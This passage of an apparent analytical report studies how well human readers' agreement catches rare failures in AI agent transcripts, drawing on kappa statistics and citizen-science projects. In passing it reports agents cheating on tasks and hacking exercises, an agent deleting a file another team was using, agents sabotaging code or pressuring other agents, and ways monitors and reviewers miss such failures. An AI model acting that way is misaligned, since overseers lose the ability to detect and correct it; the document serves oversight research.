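On the arithmetic problems, agreement was a good sign that the answer was right, and nearly all debates stopped after one round. The two-point drop in accuracy is small enough that it could be due to chance. On the multiple-choice questions, the models agreed just as strongly when they were wrong, so the scores barely helped the test distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With the test, debates ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of these questions and used more than twice as many calls as the fixed debate.

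Even the saving on arithmetic depends on what early stopping is compared with. A single round of answers with a majority vote took three calls per question and was 99.0% accurate on arithmetic and 94.4% on multiple choice. The debates had not improved accuracy, so early stopping mainly avoided unnecessary work.

Morandi also simulated scores that were correlated from one round to the next, as they probably are when debaters read each other's answers. With a correlation of 0.6, the test's rate of false consensus rose from 1.5% to 6.5%, above its 5% limit, while the number of rounds rose only slightly. An auditor could therefore see much the same saving in reads whether or not the readers were independent, and could not tell from the saving that the error rate had risen.

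An audit team could copy Morandi's preliminary check before choosing a retirement rule. The team would give several readers a set of transcripts with known answers and see whether the readers agree more often when they are right than when they are wrong.

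## Do people who review model transcripts agree, and are they right when they do?

People agree almost perfectly on whether a chatbot refused a plainly harmful request. They agree far less on what an agent did during a task, and even strong agreement does not show that they are right.

### How a transcript differs from a galaxy image

A volunteer can take in a whole galaxy image at a glance, but an agent transcript takes much longer to read. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,000 artificial agent runs for testing safety monitors. These are short by current standards, but they average nine turns and 3,950 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. In some of them, the agent obtains a permission or a piece of information early on, when this looks harmless, and misuses it several turns later. A reader who skims the early part may not see why the later step is dangerous.

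The meaning of a sentence can also depend on where it appears in the transcript. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one AI agent could persuade another to approve a flawed proposal, and asked people to check the transcripts. One question was whether the first agent had changed its proposal to win approval. An offer to fix the code counts as a change if the agent is still seeking approval, but not if it has already accepted a rejection. The reviewer has to find the offer and work out whether the agent was still seeking approval at that point.

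Reviewing some transcripts also takes specialist knowledge. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a thorough human review of one transcript can take extensive research and is often feasible only with AI help. Smith and colleagues told their readers that they didn't need to be experts or follow the technical details. A reader without that knowledge may still spot a threat, but is unlikely to notice that an agent has sabotaged code the reader can't follow.

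Even a reader who understands every step of a transcript may not know whether a label applies to it. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave models arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong answers. In one run, the calculator gave 2 × 3 as 5. The model used 6 instead, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error, and its final answer was right. Whether the model checked the calculator's result depends on whether using the correct value without comment counts as checking.

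### How often readers agree

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If two readers each flag 10% of transcripts at random, they will agree on about 82% of them, mainly because both leave most transcripts unflagged. If two readers with the same flagging rate agree on 91%, kappa is 0.5.

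In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) report some of the highest agreement figures. They sent four models harmful requests, many of them partly in Chinese or Spanish. Two annotators read 185 of the replies without knowing which model had written them or how automatic judges had labelled them. The annotators disagreed twice on whether the model had refused and, leaving out two replies with an "uncertain" rating, once on whether it had given useful help with the harmful request. Each item was one reply to one request, and the annotators could see the original request in English.

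Adeniji and colleagues asked two annotators to label 40 of their arithmetic transcripts, again without the automatic labels. The annotators agreed on whether the final answers were right, but only weakly on whether the model had really checked its work. Smith and colleagues recruited 247 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research, to read 300 transcripts of agents trying to influence each other. Two people read each of 53 transcripts, so the team could compare their answers.

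Clearer instructions help only up to a point. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, studied seven labelling tasks unrelated to AI safety. They had ten professional annotators try about 50 items per task, collected the annotators' questions and rewrote the guidelines. Five annotators then labelled each of 1,500 items per task, and agreement still varied widely.

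| What readers judged | Readers per item | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gave harmful help (Zhou and colleagues) | 2 | 0.96 |
| Whether a model refused (Zhou and colleagues) | 2 | 0.95 |
| Type of billing, 31 options (Ke and colleagues) | 5 | 0.84 |
| Privacy of medical text, 2 options (Ke and colleagues) | 5 | 0.39 |
| Whether a model checked its work (Adeniji and colleagues) | 2 | 0.29 |
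| Influence between agents, two comparisons (Smith and colleagues) | 2 | 0.27 and 0.14 |

These studies differ in item length, reader training and the questions asked, so the table can't show which matters most. The billing task does suggest that people can agree on a complicated question if the guidelines settle most cases.

Raw agreement can be high even when kappa is low. Smith and colleagues' pairs of readers agreed 68% of the time in the comparison where kappa was 0.27 and 76% of the time in the one where it was 0.14, but chance alone would have produced about 56% and 72%. Two automatic judges in Zhou and colleagues' study gave the same verdict on 99.2% of one model's 2,691 replies. Kappa was still only 0.08, because one judge flagged 5 replies as unsafe and the other flagged 19, with only one reply in common.

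None of this shows whether the readers were right. Zhou and colleagues treated their annotators' labels as the correct answers once an author had settled the few disputes. Li and colleagues separately had three graduate students who worked on agent safety label 50 unsafe runs, then compared those labels with the team's final ones. The students matched the final labels 85% of the time on where the risk came from and on the harm it caused, but only 67% of the time on what the agent had done wrong. Since all 50 runs were unsafe, the exercise could not measure how often a reader would pass an unsafe run as clean, which an auditor needs to know before choosing a retirement rule.

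### What disagreement can reveal

Readers may disagree because one of them made a mistake. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes two other possible causes. Each cause needs a different response.

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A reader asked to judge only the model's reply also judges the user's prompt | Better training and checks |
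| Ambiguous policy | A ban on "offensive language" does not say whether quoting it in a lesson is allowed | Clearer wording |
| Different values | Readers have different views of what is harmful | A decision about how to take account of those views |

The boundary between ambiguity and values is often blurred, because clarifying a policy can mean choosing between people's values.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes an ambiguous case. To check the automatic judges, a reviewer assessed 30 audits without seeing the judges' verdicts. One rubric covered any "editing, creating, or deleting files while answering", with no exception for immaterial edits, but the reviewer let some pass as immaterial. The paper attributes the disagreement to the reviewer's misinterpretation and warns that an unstated threshold would change what the audit measures.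 That is reasonable, but an auditor might also conclude that the rubric needs a sentence about trivial edits.

The pattern of disagreements can help identify their cause. In a pilot study, Zhou and colleagues compared two automatic judges on the same replies. Their disagreements about refusals were split almost evenly, 25 one way and 24 the other, as expected from random errors. On unsafe answers, the first judge flagged 152 replies, and the second flagged 147 of those plus 266 more. The first judge therefore rated 6.4% of the replies unsafe, and the second 17.4%. The judges probably applied different thresholds for how much detail makes an answer dangerous, and an auditor could not determine which threshold to use by adding a third vote.

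A majority label doesn't show why annotators disagreed. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three experienced annotators labelled 200 runs of coding agents, and the majority decided each label. One question was whether the agent had used more resources than was reasonable. If two annotators interpret "reasonable" generously and outvote a stricter colleague, the final label is the same as if the colleague had made a mistake.

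Early retirement can keep the disagreement from appearing. Suppose 20% of readers would consider some behaviour unsafe. If a transcript retires after five clean reads in a row, there is a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power) that it retires before any of them sees it. Weighting readers by their record, as SWAP does, has a similar effect. The answers to the planted transcripts reflect the auditor's interpretation of the policy, so a reader who interprets it more strictly will seem to raise false alarms and will lose influence. This weighting is useful once the policy is settled, but before then it suppresses evidence that the policy is unclear.

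Asking readers to explain their decisions is slow, and people often can't explain them accurately. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer how each annotator decides from the labels they give. Their software records which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, then fits a simple rule that predicts the annotator's answers. They applied this to DICES, a dataset of human safety ratings, and found that demographic groups differed systematically in what they treated as unsafe. An auditor could try this with transcripts, but early stopping would leave fewer readings of the same transcript to compare.

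It would be simpler to ask about the facts and the policy separately. Readers could record whether the agent edited a file, and the auditor could decide afterwards which edits count as failures.

### When an AI suggestion produces the agreement

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how seeing a model's suggestions affects annotators. Its 410 participants read short excerpts from community conversations, such as discussions of COVID vaccination, and chose the themes that applied. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some participants worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

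| Annotators who chose a label that GPT-4 suggested | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% of labels | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 38% when pre-highlighted |

The annotators worked separately, as Zooniverse volunteers do, but they had all seen the same suggestion. A retirement rule would still have treated their answers as independent. Agreement also rose when the form disclosed that the suggestions came from an AI. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident than those without, but were no faster.

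Choosing themes is more subjective than looking for a break-in, so the effect may be weaker in a safety audit. The experiment also showed that a model's suggestions can distort a test of that model. GPT-4 scored 0.47 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure when the researchers used the unaided annotators' labels as the correct answers, and 0.79 when they used labels from people who had seen its suggestions. An audit team could similarly overestimate its scanner if the people checking the scanner can see its verdicts.

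Transcript reviewers have worked under similar conditions. In a separate review for Adeniji and colleagues' paper, one author checked 90 transcripts with the automatic labels on screen, and for 67 of them confirmed every label in one step. Adeniji and colleagues acknowledge that this favours agreement. Li and colleagues had at least two reviewers check each of their 1,000 runs along with its existing labels, and the reviewers changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only five. The labels may have been that accurate, since the software had designed each run to be safe or unsafe, but reviewers are also more likely to accept a label they can see. Smith and colleagues used a better order, in which readers answered questions from their own reading of the transcript before seeing what the automatic scorer had flagged.

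The same problem would arise if five reviewers all received one AI summary of a transcript. In the running example, an independent reader has a 10% chance of missing a conspicuous failure, so all five would miss it once in 100,000 times. Suppose the summary leaves out 13% of failures, the share of unsafe runs that GPT-5.4 failed to flag in Li and colleagues' tests. If the reviewers look only at the parts of the transcript that the summary mentions, at least 13% of failures will get past all five. A better model would omit fewer failures, but adding reviewers still wouldn't recover the ones it omitted.

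A summary can also describe events from the agent's point of view, as happened in the Hugging Face investigation. Every reviewer would then start with the same one-sided account.

### How long a read takes

For *AgentHop*, a test of how well agents find answers in research papers, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had seven graduate students check 1,078 multiple-choice questions using AI-written notes as a guide. The instructions set a limit of three minutes per question. The median review took 88 seconds, excluding 187 reviews that lasted more than five minutes, on the assumption that the student had stepped away. Even with the time limit and this exclusion, the median for individual students ranged from 56 to 211 seconds.

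Agent transcripts take much longer. Smith and colleagues' readers needed between 10 and 40 minutes for each one, although most had no more than eight turns. At that rate, reading each of the 100,000 transcripts in the running example once would take one person about 10 to 42 working years of 1,600 hours.

| Time per read | Reading each transcript once |
|---|---|
| 88 seconds | 1.5 working years |
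| 10 minutes | 10 working years |
| 40 minutes | 42 working years |

At $15 an hour, a read of 10 to 40 minutes costs $2.50 to $10, so reading every transcript once would cost $250,000 to $1 million. Ke and colleagues paid about 8 cents per label for their much shorter items.

Even 40 minutes would not be enough for the longest transcripts. At 250 words a minute, reading a million tokens would take about 50 hours. Five such readings are unlikely, so in practice a "read" will mean searching the transcript and reading selected passages. If all the readers use the same search tool, they may select the same passages.

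### Who can read the transcripts

Volunteers would not need to be paid, but an auditor could not show them most real conversations, because users tell chatbots about their health and paste in confidential work documents. Deleting names is not always enough, because the rest of a conversation may still identify the person. Someone or something also has to read the text first to find what to delete.

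A public project could also spread the material that the audit is meant to find. If a model has explained how to make a weapon or break into a company's network, each volunteer who opens the transcript gets the instructions. The auditor can't remove all such transcripts beforehand without knowing where they are. A scanner could hold back suspicious transcripts, but then volunteers would see only the ones it didn't flag, including any dangerous ones it missed.

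Some transcripts, such as conversations about suicide or abuse, would be distressing to read. A rule that requires several people to confirm a failure would show the worst of these to the most readers. Escalating a transcript to an expert after the first flag would spare the other readers, though the expert would have more false alarms to check.

Volunteers could more safely read transcripts of staged tests with invented users and no dangerous instructions. For example, participants in Smith and colleagues' study read about agents arguing over code reviews and data-protection rules. For most other transcripts, an auditor would need employees, contractors or outside evaluators who have agreed to keep the contents confidential.

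If the group of readers is small, each reader would see enough planted transcripts for the auditor to measure their accuracy well. But readers who have had the same training and discuss their work together are likely to miss the same things.

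## Why does agreement say so little when failures are rare?

Two readers who agree that a transcript is clean add little certainty, because it was almost certainly clean before either of them read it. In the running example, 10 of the 100,000 transcripts are failures, so each transcript starts with a 99.990% chance of being clean. That chance rises to 99.996% after one reader judges it clean, and to about 99.997% after two do. These figures come from the example's assumed rates, not from a real audit.

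Two clean reads cut the chance that a transcript is a failure from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 38,000. But a rule that requires two clean reads would retire about 96,000 transcripts, including an average of 2.5 of the ten failures, each with a unanimous verdict.

Accuracy, the share of transcripts that get the right label, doesn't help judge such a rule. An auditor who retired every transcript unread would be 99.99% accurate. Reading the transcripts lowers accuracy, because each round adds far more false alarms than it finds failures. The table counts any flag as a verdict of "failure".

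| What the auditor does | Accuracy | Failures found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Retires everything unread | 99.99% | 0 |
| Has each transcript read once | 98.0% | 6 |
| Has each transcript read twice | 96.0% | 7.5 |

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions, uses two more informative measures: the share of unethical cases that a model misses, and precision, the share of its flags that are right. The benchmark calculates precision as if 8% of cases were unethical. To count as useful, a monitor had to miss at most 25% of unethical cases and have at least 70% precision. No tested model met both thresholds. In the running example, reading every transcript once misses 40% of the failures, and only 0.3% of the flags are right.

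### How much does a flag prove?

That 0.3% comes from the same odds calculation that SWAP uses. Readers flag 60% of failures on average and 2% of clean transcripts, so one flag multiplies the odds of a failure by 30, from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 330.

A second opinion helps a good deal. If two people read every transcript, both would flag, on average, 4.5 of the ten failures and about 40 of the clean transcripts, so a transcript with two flags has a 10% chance of being a failure. With three readers, a transcript that all three flag has about an 83% chance. But only 3.8 of the ten failures would get all three flags, and nearly all of those would be conspicuous, so an auditor who requires three flags would miss most of the subtle failures.

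The lead-of-three rule has the same weakness. If readers are right 85% of the time, a lead of three for "failure" multiplies the odds of failure by 182, however common failures are. In the running example, those odds start at 1 to 9,999, so a transcript with that lead has only a 1.8% chance of being a failure. The chance would be 99.5% if failures and clean transcripts were equally common. If the auditor applied the rule to the whole collection, "failure" would win for about 557 transcripts, and 547 of them would be clean. The auditor would need a lead of eight to be 99% sure that a transcript was a failure.

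Automatic detectors have this problem too, and a test set with many failures can hide it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that catches 63% of failed agent runs and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. Its precision was at least 97% on test data in which 87% of runs had failed. Its precision would be 25% at a failure rate of 5%, 6% at a failure rate of 1%, and 0.06% at the running example's prevalence.

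*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar drop for detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector would score a hijacked run higher than a normal run 88% of the time. But it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of runs were hijacked, and about 250 if 0.1% were.

### When voting makes things worse

The usual argument for asking several people comes from the 1785 jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. The theorem concerns a group whose members judge independently and choose between two answers by majority vote. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, the group's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each member is more likely to be wrong, that chance falls instead.

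Each reader has only a 30% chance of noticing a subtle failure, so the second case applies. The table shows the results of majority voting in the running example.

| Readers who must flag | Conspicuous failures caught | Subtle failures caught | Total found, out of 10 | Clean transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 30% | 6.0 | 2,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 5.9 | 118 |
| 5 of 9 | 99.9% | 9.9% | 5.5 | fewer than 1 |

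Nine readers voting on each output do nine times the work of one reader and find fewer failures, but they raise almost no false alarms. There is a 96% chance that at least one of the nine flags a given subtle failure. That would be enough if a single flag sent the output to an expert, but the other readers usually outvote whoever flagged it.

An auditor might not expect this, because readers who each judge 98% of all transcripts correctly look competent. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why an overall figure like this is not enough. In a more realistic version of the theorem, jurors must be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. Readers who are nearly always right about clean transcripts can still fail the first condition if they are no more likely to be right than wrong about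 transcripts that contain failures.

Even the readers' average sensitivity of 60% is misleading, because it combines 90% for conspicuous failures with 30% for subtle ones. Majority voting improves sensitivity that is above one half and worsens sensitivity that is below it, so a vote would catch more of the conspicuous failures than a single reader would, but fewer of the subtle ones. Before using a majority vote, an auditor would need to measure sensitivity separately for each kind of failure, including the hardest.

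### How common are the failures auditors look for?

Some of the lowest published failure rates come from ordinary conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ways the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because the chatbot confirmed a delusion. About 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) showed signs that the user had taken distorted actions.

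The true rate of distorted actions may be higher, since users who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always come back to say so. It could also be lower. The classifier's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but when failures are this rare, false alarms can still make up most of the estimate. Wrongly labelling 1 conversation in 5,600 would be enough to produce the whole 0.018%.

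Rates also differ by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. If a collection mixes the two, no single starting probability suits every transcript.

Cheating by agents is often much more common. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The rates at the upper end were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The estimates are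 rough, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the differences between models are large enough to change how informative agreement is.

The next table shows results calculated for the same readers at several of these rates. The one-flag column uses the running example's readers, and the other uses readers who are right 85% of the time.

| What the auditor is looking for | Prevalence | Chance of a failure after one flag | Chance after a lead of three for "failure" |
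|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in the running example | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Distorted actions, Claude.ai | 0.018% | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| Severe potential to distort reality, Claude.ai | 0.076% | 2.2% | 12% |
| Cheating, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 19% | 59% |
| Cheating, Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 72% | 94% |
| Cheating, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 98% | 99.7% |

At the rates near the bottom of the table, consensus labelling works much as it does for galaxies. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, a lead of three for "clean" would also be right about 99% of the time. But a majority vote is unreliable for subtle failures even when they are common. If readers noticed only 30% of the runs in which a model cheated, most of those runs would still get the wrong label.

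An auditor rarely knows in advance how common failures are, and earlier audits can be a poor guide. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, describes a check of 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted hacking exercises. With no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating. An earlier study had found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs, and NIST, the US standards agency, had found it in 0.3% of all logs from a hacking benchmark. These figures cover different models, and NIST's includes failed runs, so they are not directly comparable.

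Low reported failure rates may also reflect missed cases. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, but warns that its review tool may have overlooked others. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its cheating rates as lower bounds for the same reason. An auditor who uses a low detection rate as the starting probability of failure will give too little weight to flags.

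Prevalence can even vary between agents doing the same work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed agents in networks of 256, where they could see their neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If one of the running example's readers flagged a transcript, the chance of cheating would be 96% in the first group and 38% in the second. After one clean read, it would still be 24% in the first group, but less than 1% in the second. It would make sense to require more clean reads for transcripts of agents with a cheating neighbour.

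### Would a stricter threshold solve the problem?

Requiring more agreement works as calculated only if readers make their mistakes independently, and people often overlook the same things. An auditor could raise the required lead from three to eight if three is too weak, or the required number of clean reads from two to ten if two let failures through. Space Warps took this approach when it set its rejection threshold at 1 in 10 million.

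*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows how much a small shared fault matters. In its example, witnesses view a police line-up containing a suspect who is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. There is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out. If it is, every witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not.

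With these figures, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. The calculated probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three witnesses and falls to about 59% after ten. Even if the suspect is guilty, ten witnesses are so unlikely to all identify them in a fair line-up that a biased line-up becomes a serious alternative explanation.

A shared blind spot would similarly limit how much we can learn from clean verdicts. Suppose each subtle failure in the running example has a 50% chance of being invisible to everyone, perhaps because the agent's explanation is convincing, and each reader has a 60% chance of noticing any failure that is visible. The average sensitivity for subtle failures is still 30%, but extra reads now help much less.

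| Clean reads required | Failures retired, independent readers | Failures retired, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

The two cases look identical after one read, so an auditor could not tell which one applies by measuring each reader's average sensitivity. A rule of ten clean reads would require about 900,000 reads for the whole collection and would still retire a quarter of the failures. Software that assumed the reads were independent would underestimate the risk in each retired transcript by a factor of about 18.

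Flags also lose value if readers are suspicious of the same harmless transcripts. Suppose all the false alarms come from the 4% of clean transcripts that look dangerous, and each reader flags these half the time. The overall false alarm rate is still 2%, but two readers would both flag about 1,000 clean transcripts instead of 40. The chance that two flags indicate a real failure would fall from 10% to 0.4%, and with three flags it would fall from 83% to less than 1%. Automatic detectors have this weakness. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* tested three on this point, and all three flagged difficult normal runs more often than ordinary ones.

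Keeping readers apart prevents them from copying each other, but it doesn't make their errors independent. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, by Dietrich and List, notes that jurors usually see one shared body of evidence, which can mislead all of them if it is misleading. As *Jury Theorems* puts it, the group "cannot beat the facts". In an audit, the shared evidence is the transcript. If it leaves out a command that the agent ran, a hundred careful readers could all call it clean. The auditor would need another source, such as records from the computer the agent used, to find out what happened.

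## What rare things have volunteer crowds missed?

Researchers sometimes know what an image contains before volunteers see it, so citizen-science projects can show how often separate readers overlook the same things. Crowds do well on things that stand out, but volunteers missed a third of the known gravitational lenses in one survey and reported nothing in 15% of the animal photos in another.

### Known lenses that volunteers rejected

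Space Warps, the lens search for which astronomers developed SWAP, could check its volunteers against two sets of known lenses. The first was about 5,700 simulated lenses that the team had planted among the survey images. Marshall and colleagues report that volunteers detected 94% of these in the first stage. The second was 59 real lenses that two computer programs had already found in the same survey. Astronomers had confirmed 33 with further observations, and the other 26 were the second program's most promising finds. According to *Space Warps II*, volunteers detected 39 of the 59 (66%) in the first stage, and only 34 were left after the second.

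With so few real lenses, chance could explain a figure between about 53% and 77%, but not one as high as 94%. The gap arose mainly because the team had chosen simulated lenses that people could see. Marshall and colleagues warned that volunteers would probably find a smaller share of the real ones.

The real lenses that volunteers missed were mostly faint, with images close to the bright galaxy in front. One of the two programs, RingFinder, is good at finding these because it subtracts the galaxy's light before searching. Volunteers saw the galaxy at full brightness and missed 15 of RingFinder's 33 lenses, compared with about 5 of the other program's 26. About half of the 15 were hard for anyone to see. The others had faint blue smudges that the team thought volunteers should have noticed.

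The team looked for other explanations and found that the missed lenses had received about as many reads as the detected ones, but fewer from good volunteers. Most of their reads came from people with weak or short records who saw no lens, and each of those reads slightly lowered the estimated probability that the image contained one. The few volunteers with strong records mostly did see a lens, but the other reads outweighed theirs. Volunteers were no more likely to miss a lens near the edge of an image.

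When the team reran the analysis with only the most influential reads and a lower detection threshold, it recovered between a third and 40% of the missed lenses and lost none of those already found. That raised the detection rate to about 80%, though it would probably also let through more false detections. So good readers could see some of the missed lenses, but not enough of those readers had been shown them. An auditor could reduce such misses by having at least one reader with a strong record see each transcript before it is retired.

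Even 66% may be too high. Volunteers could check the project's forum, where the known lenses were labelled, before they answered. The test also leaves out any lens that both programs had missed. *Space Warps II* concludes from the theory of how lenses form that the programs and the volunteers together have found only a small share of the tightest lenses.

### Rare species in the Serengeti

*A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) compared Snapshot Serengeti's results with experts' answers for 3,829 images. The crowd's answer for each image was the species with the most votes, and it matched the experts' answer 97.9% of the time. A single volunteer was right about 85% of the time, and a single expert 96.6%.

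In random samples of the recorded votes, five readers per image gave the right species about 90% of the time and ten gave it 95% of the time. Accuracy levelled off near 98% after 20 readers.

These averages mostly reflect common animals such as wildebeest and zebra. The crowd was right about every giraffe and hippopotamus, but its accuracy was only 70% for jackals and 50% for aardwolves, small, insect-eating relatives of the hyena. In general, the rarer a species was, the more often volunteers missed it and the more often they reported it when it wasn't there.

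Errors also depend on how distinctive a species looks. The crowd identified porcupines perfectly, even though volunteers reported them in only 288 image sets, compared with 561 for jackals. No other animal in the Serengeti looks like a porcupine, but jackals are easy to confuse with other animals of a similar size and shape.

More readers did not always help. For jackals and aardwolves, accuracy improved up to about ten reads and then rose more slowly. For civets, genets and striped hyenas, accuracy was still low after 30 reads, mainly because volunteers kept reporting these animals in photos of something else. Swanson and colleagues note that people are especially eager to report a rare species. In an audit, such errors would produce false alarms rather than missed failures.

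The figures for individual rare species are rough. For Swanson and colleagues' 2015 description of the data, experts checked 4,149 image sets and found only three with jackals and two with aardwolves. The crowd identified one of each correctly. An auditor who checks a random sample of transcripts would have the same difficulty with rare failures, since the sample would contain few or none.

That check also left out the error that matters most to an auditor, an animal that all the volunteers missed. The experts looked only at image sets "containing animals", and the published results exclude every image set that retired as blank. If the first five volunteers all missed a leopard, the image retired and nobody counted it as a mistake. Ahuja, Rosser and Grover (2021) later wrote in *Is that a Duiker or Dik Dik Next to the Giraffe?* that the sample included images with no animals, which contradicts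 the original description.

Volunteers found no animal in roughly 877,000 of the 1.2 million image sets. If 1% of those sets contained an animal, the crowd missed about 8,800 animal sightings, more than its total for giraffes (8,386). The true share could be much lower or higher.

### Animals that the majority voted away

Wildwatch Kenya, a camera-trap project that studies giraffes, had experts review 127,669 images, including ones that the crowd had called empty. The experts found 24,039 images that showed a single species. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* compares the crowd's answers with the experts' and with results from two other projects.

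| | Wildwatch Kenya | AmazonCam Tambopata (Peru) | Snapshot Serengeti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 83.4% | 93.5% | 97.9% |
| Crowd saw no animal | 15% | 2% | not measured |
| Crowd named the wrong species | 2% | 4% | not reported separately |

Snapshot Serengeti appears far more accurate than Wildwatch Kenya, but the comparison is unfair because Serengeti's accuracy check left out images retired as blank. Excluding the photos they wrongly marked as empty, Wildwatch Kenya's volunteers classified 98.0% of the remaining photos correctly, almost exactly the Serengeti figure. They were very good at naming the animals they noticed.

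In many of the photos where the crowd missed an animal, at least one volunteer had reported it. The researchers collected 21,530 photos in which at least one volunteer had reported one of six common animals, such as a giraffe or zebra. An expert confirmed that 12,197 of them contained one of the six, but the crowd's verdict was "empty" for 2,787 of these (23%). In one photo, a single volunteer reported a giraffe in the far background and nine others voted "empty".

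If the project had sent every photo with at least one report to an expert, it would have recovered all 2,787. But the expert would also have had to check about 9,300 photos with none of the six animals, more than three for each one recovered. Auditors who sent every flagged output to an expert would face the same trade-off.

Most of the missed animals were far away or only partly in the frame. At the project's open grassland site, the crowd labeled 27% of the photos of these six species empty, compared with 10% at its woodland site, where the cameras had the same settings. Distance accounted for 42% of the false empties at the grassland site.

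Volunteers also had less information than the experts. Wildwatch Kenya's cameras took one photo at a time and the website showed these in random order, so volunteers could not see whether anything had moved. The experts saw the photos in sequence, which made distant animals much easier to spot when they changed position. The other two projects usually took three photos in a row and showed them together. The projects also differed in habitat and camera sensitivity, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the extra photos. But adding more volunteers would not have supplied the missing sequence. Similarly, if all the reviewers in an audit read the same summary, adding more reviewers cannot recover what it leaves out.

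The answer buttons may have added to the problem. Neither Snapshot Serengeti nor Wildwatch Kenya had an "I don't know" button, and Swanson and colleagues found that some volunteers clicked "nothing here" when they could not identify an animal. Under the retirement rule, those clicks counted as evidence that the photo was empty. In an audit, a reader who can choose only between "clean" and "failure" might likewise mark a confusing transcript "clean".

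### Why extra readers keep missing the same items

In all these projects, some items were much harder than others, so readers tended to miss the same ones.

In the running example, a reader flags 60% of failures on average, but half of the failures are conspicuous and half are subtle. Five clean reads would leave 8.4% of the failures, nearly all of them subtle, as the table shows. If all ten failures were equally hard to see, each clean read would leave 40% of those remaining, and only 1% would be left after five (0.4 to the fifth power).

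| Clean reads so far | Conspicuous failures left | Subtle failures left | Chance that the next reader flags a remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 31% |
| 5 | almost none | 0.8 | 30% |

The first two readers find nearly all the conspicuous failures, and each later reader has about half the average chance of finding one of the rest. Reducing the share of missed failures to 1% would take 11 clean reads, not five.

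This is a milder problem than the shared blind spot, in which some failures are invisible to everyone. Here every reader has some chance of noticing each failure, so readers would find them all given enough reads. The lens search probably had both problems, since a strong reader could see some of the missed lenses but others were hard for anyone to see.

One possible solution is to measure readers' accuracy separately on easy and hard items. *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications* describes an attempt at this in Supernova Hunters, a project where volunteers look for supernovae (exploding stars) among false signals caused by the camera or the image processing. The volunteers were very good at recognising bright supernovae but did worse on faint ones, so the team had SWAP record each volunteer's accuracy separately at different levels of brightness.

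The improvement was small. With a threshold that let through 5% of the false signals, the share of real detections missed fell from 41.0% to 39.7%. Better records make the probabilities more accurate, but they don't help anyone see a faint object. Auditors would also find it harder to sort items by difficulty, because a transcript has no measure of difficulty as simple as brightness.

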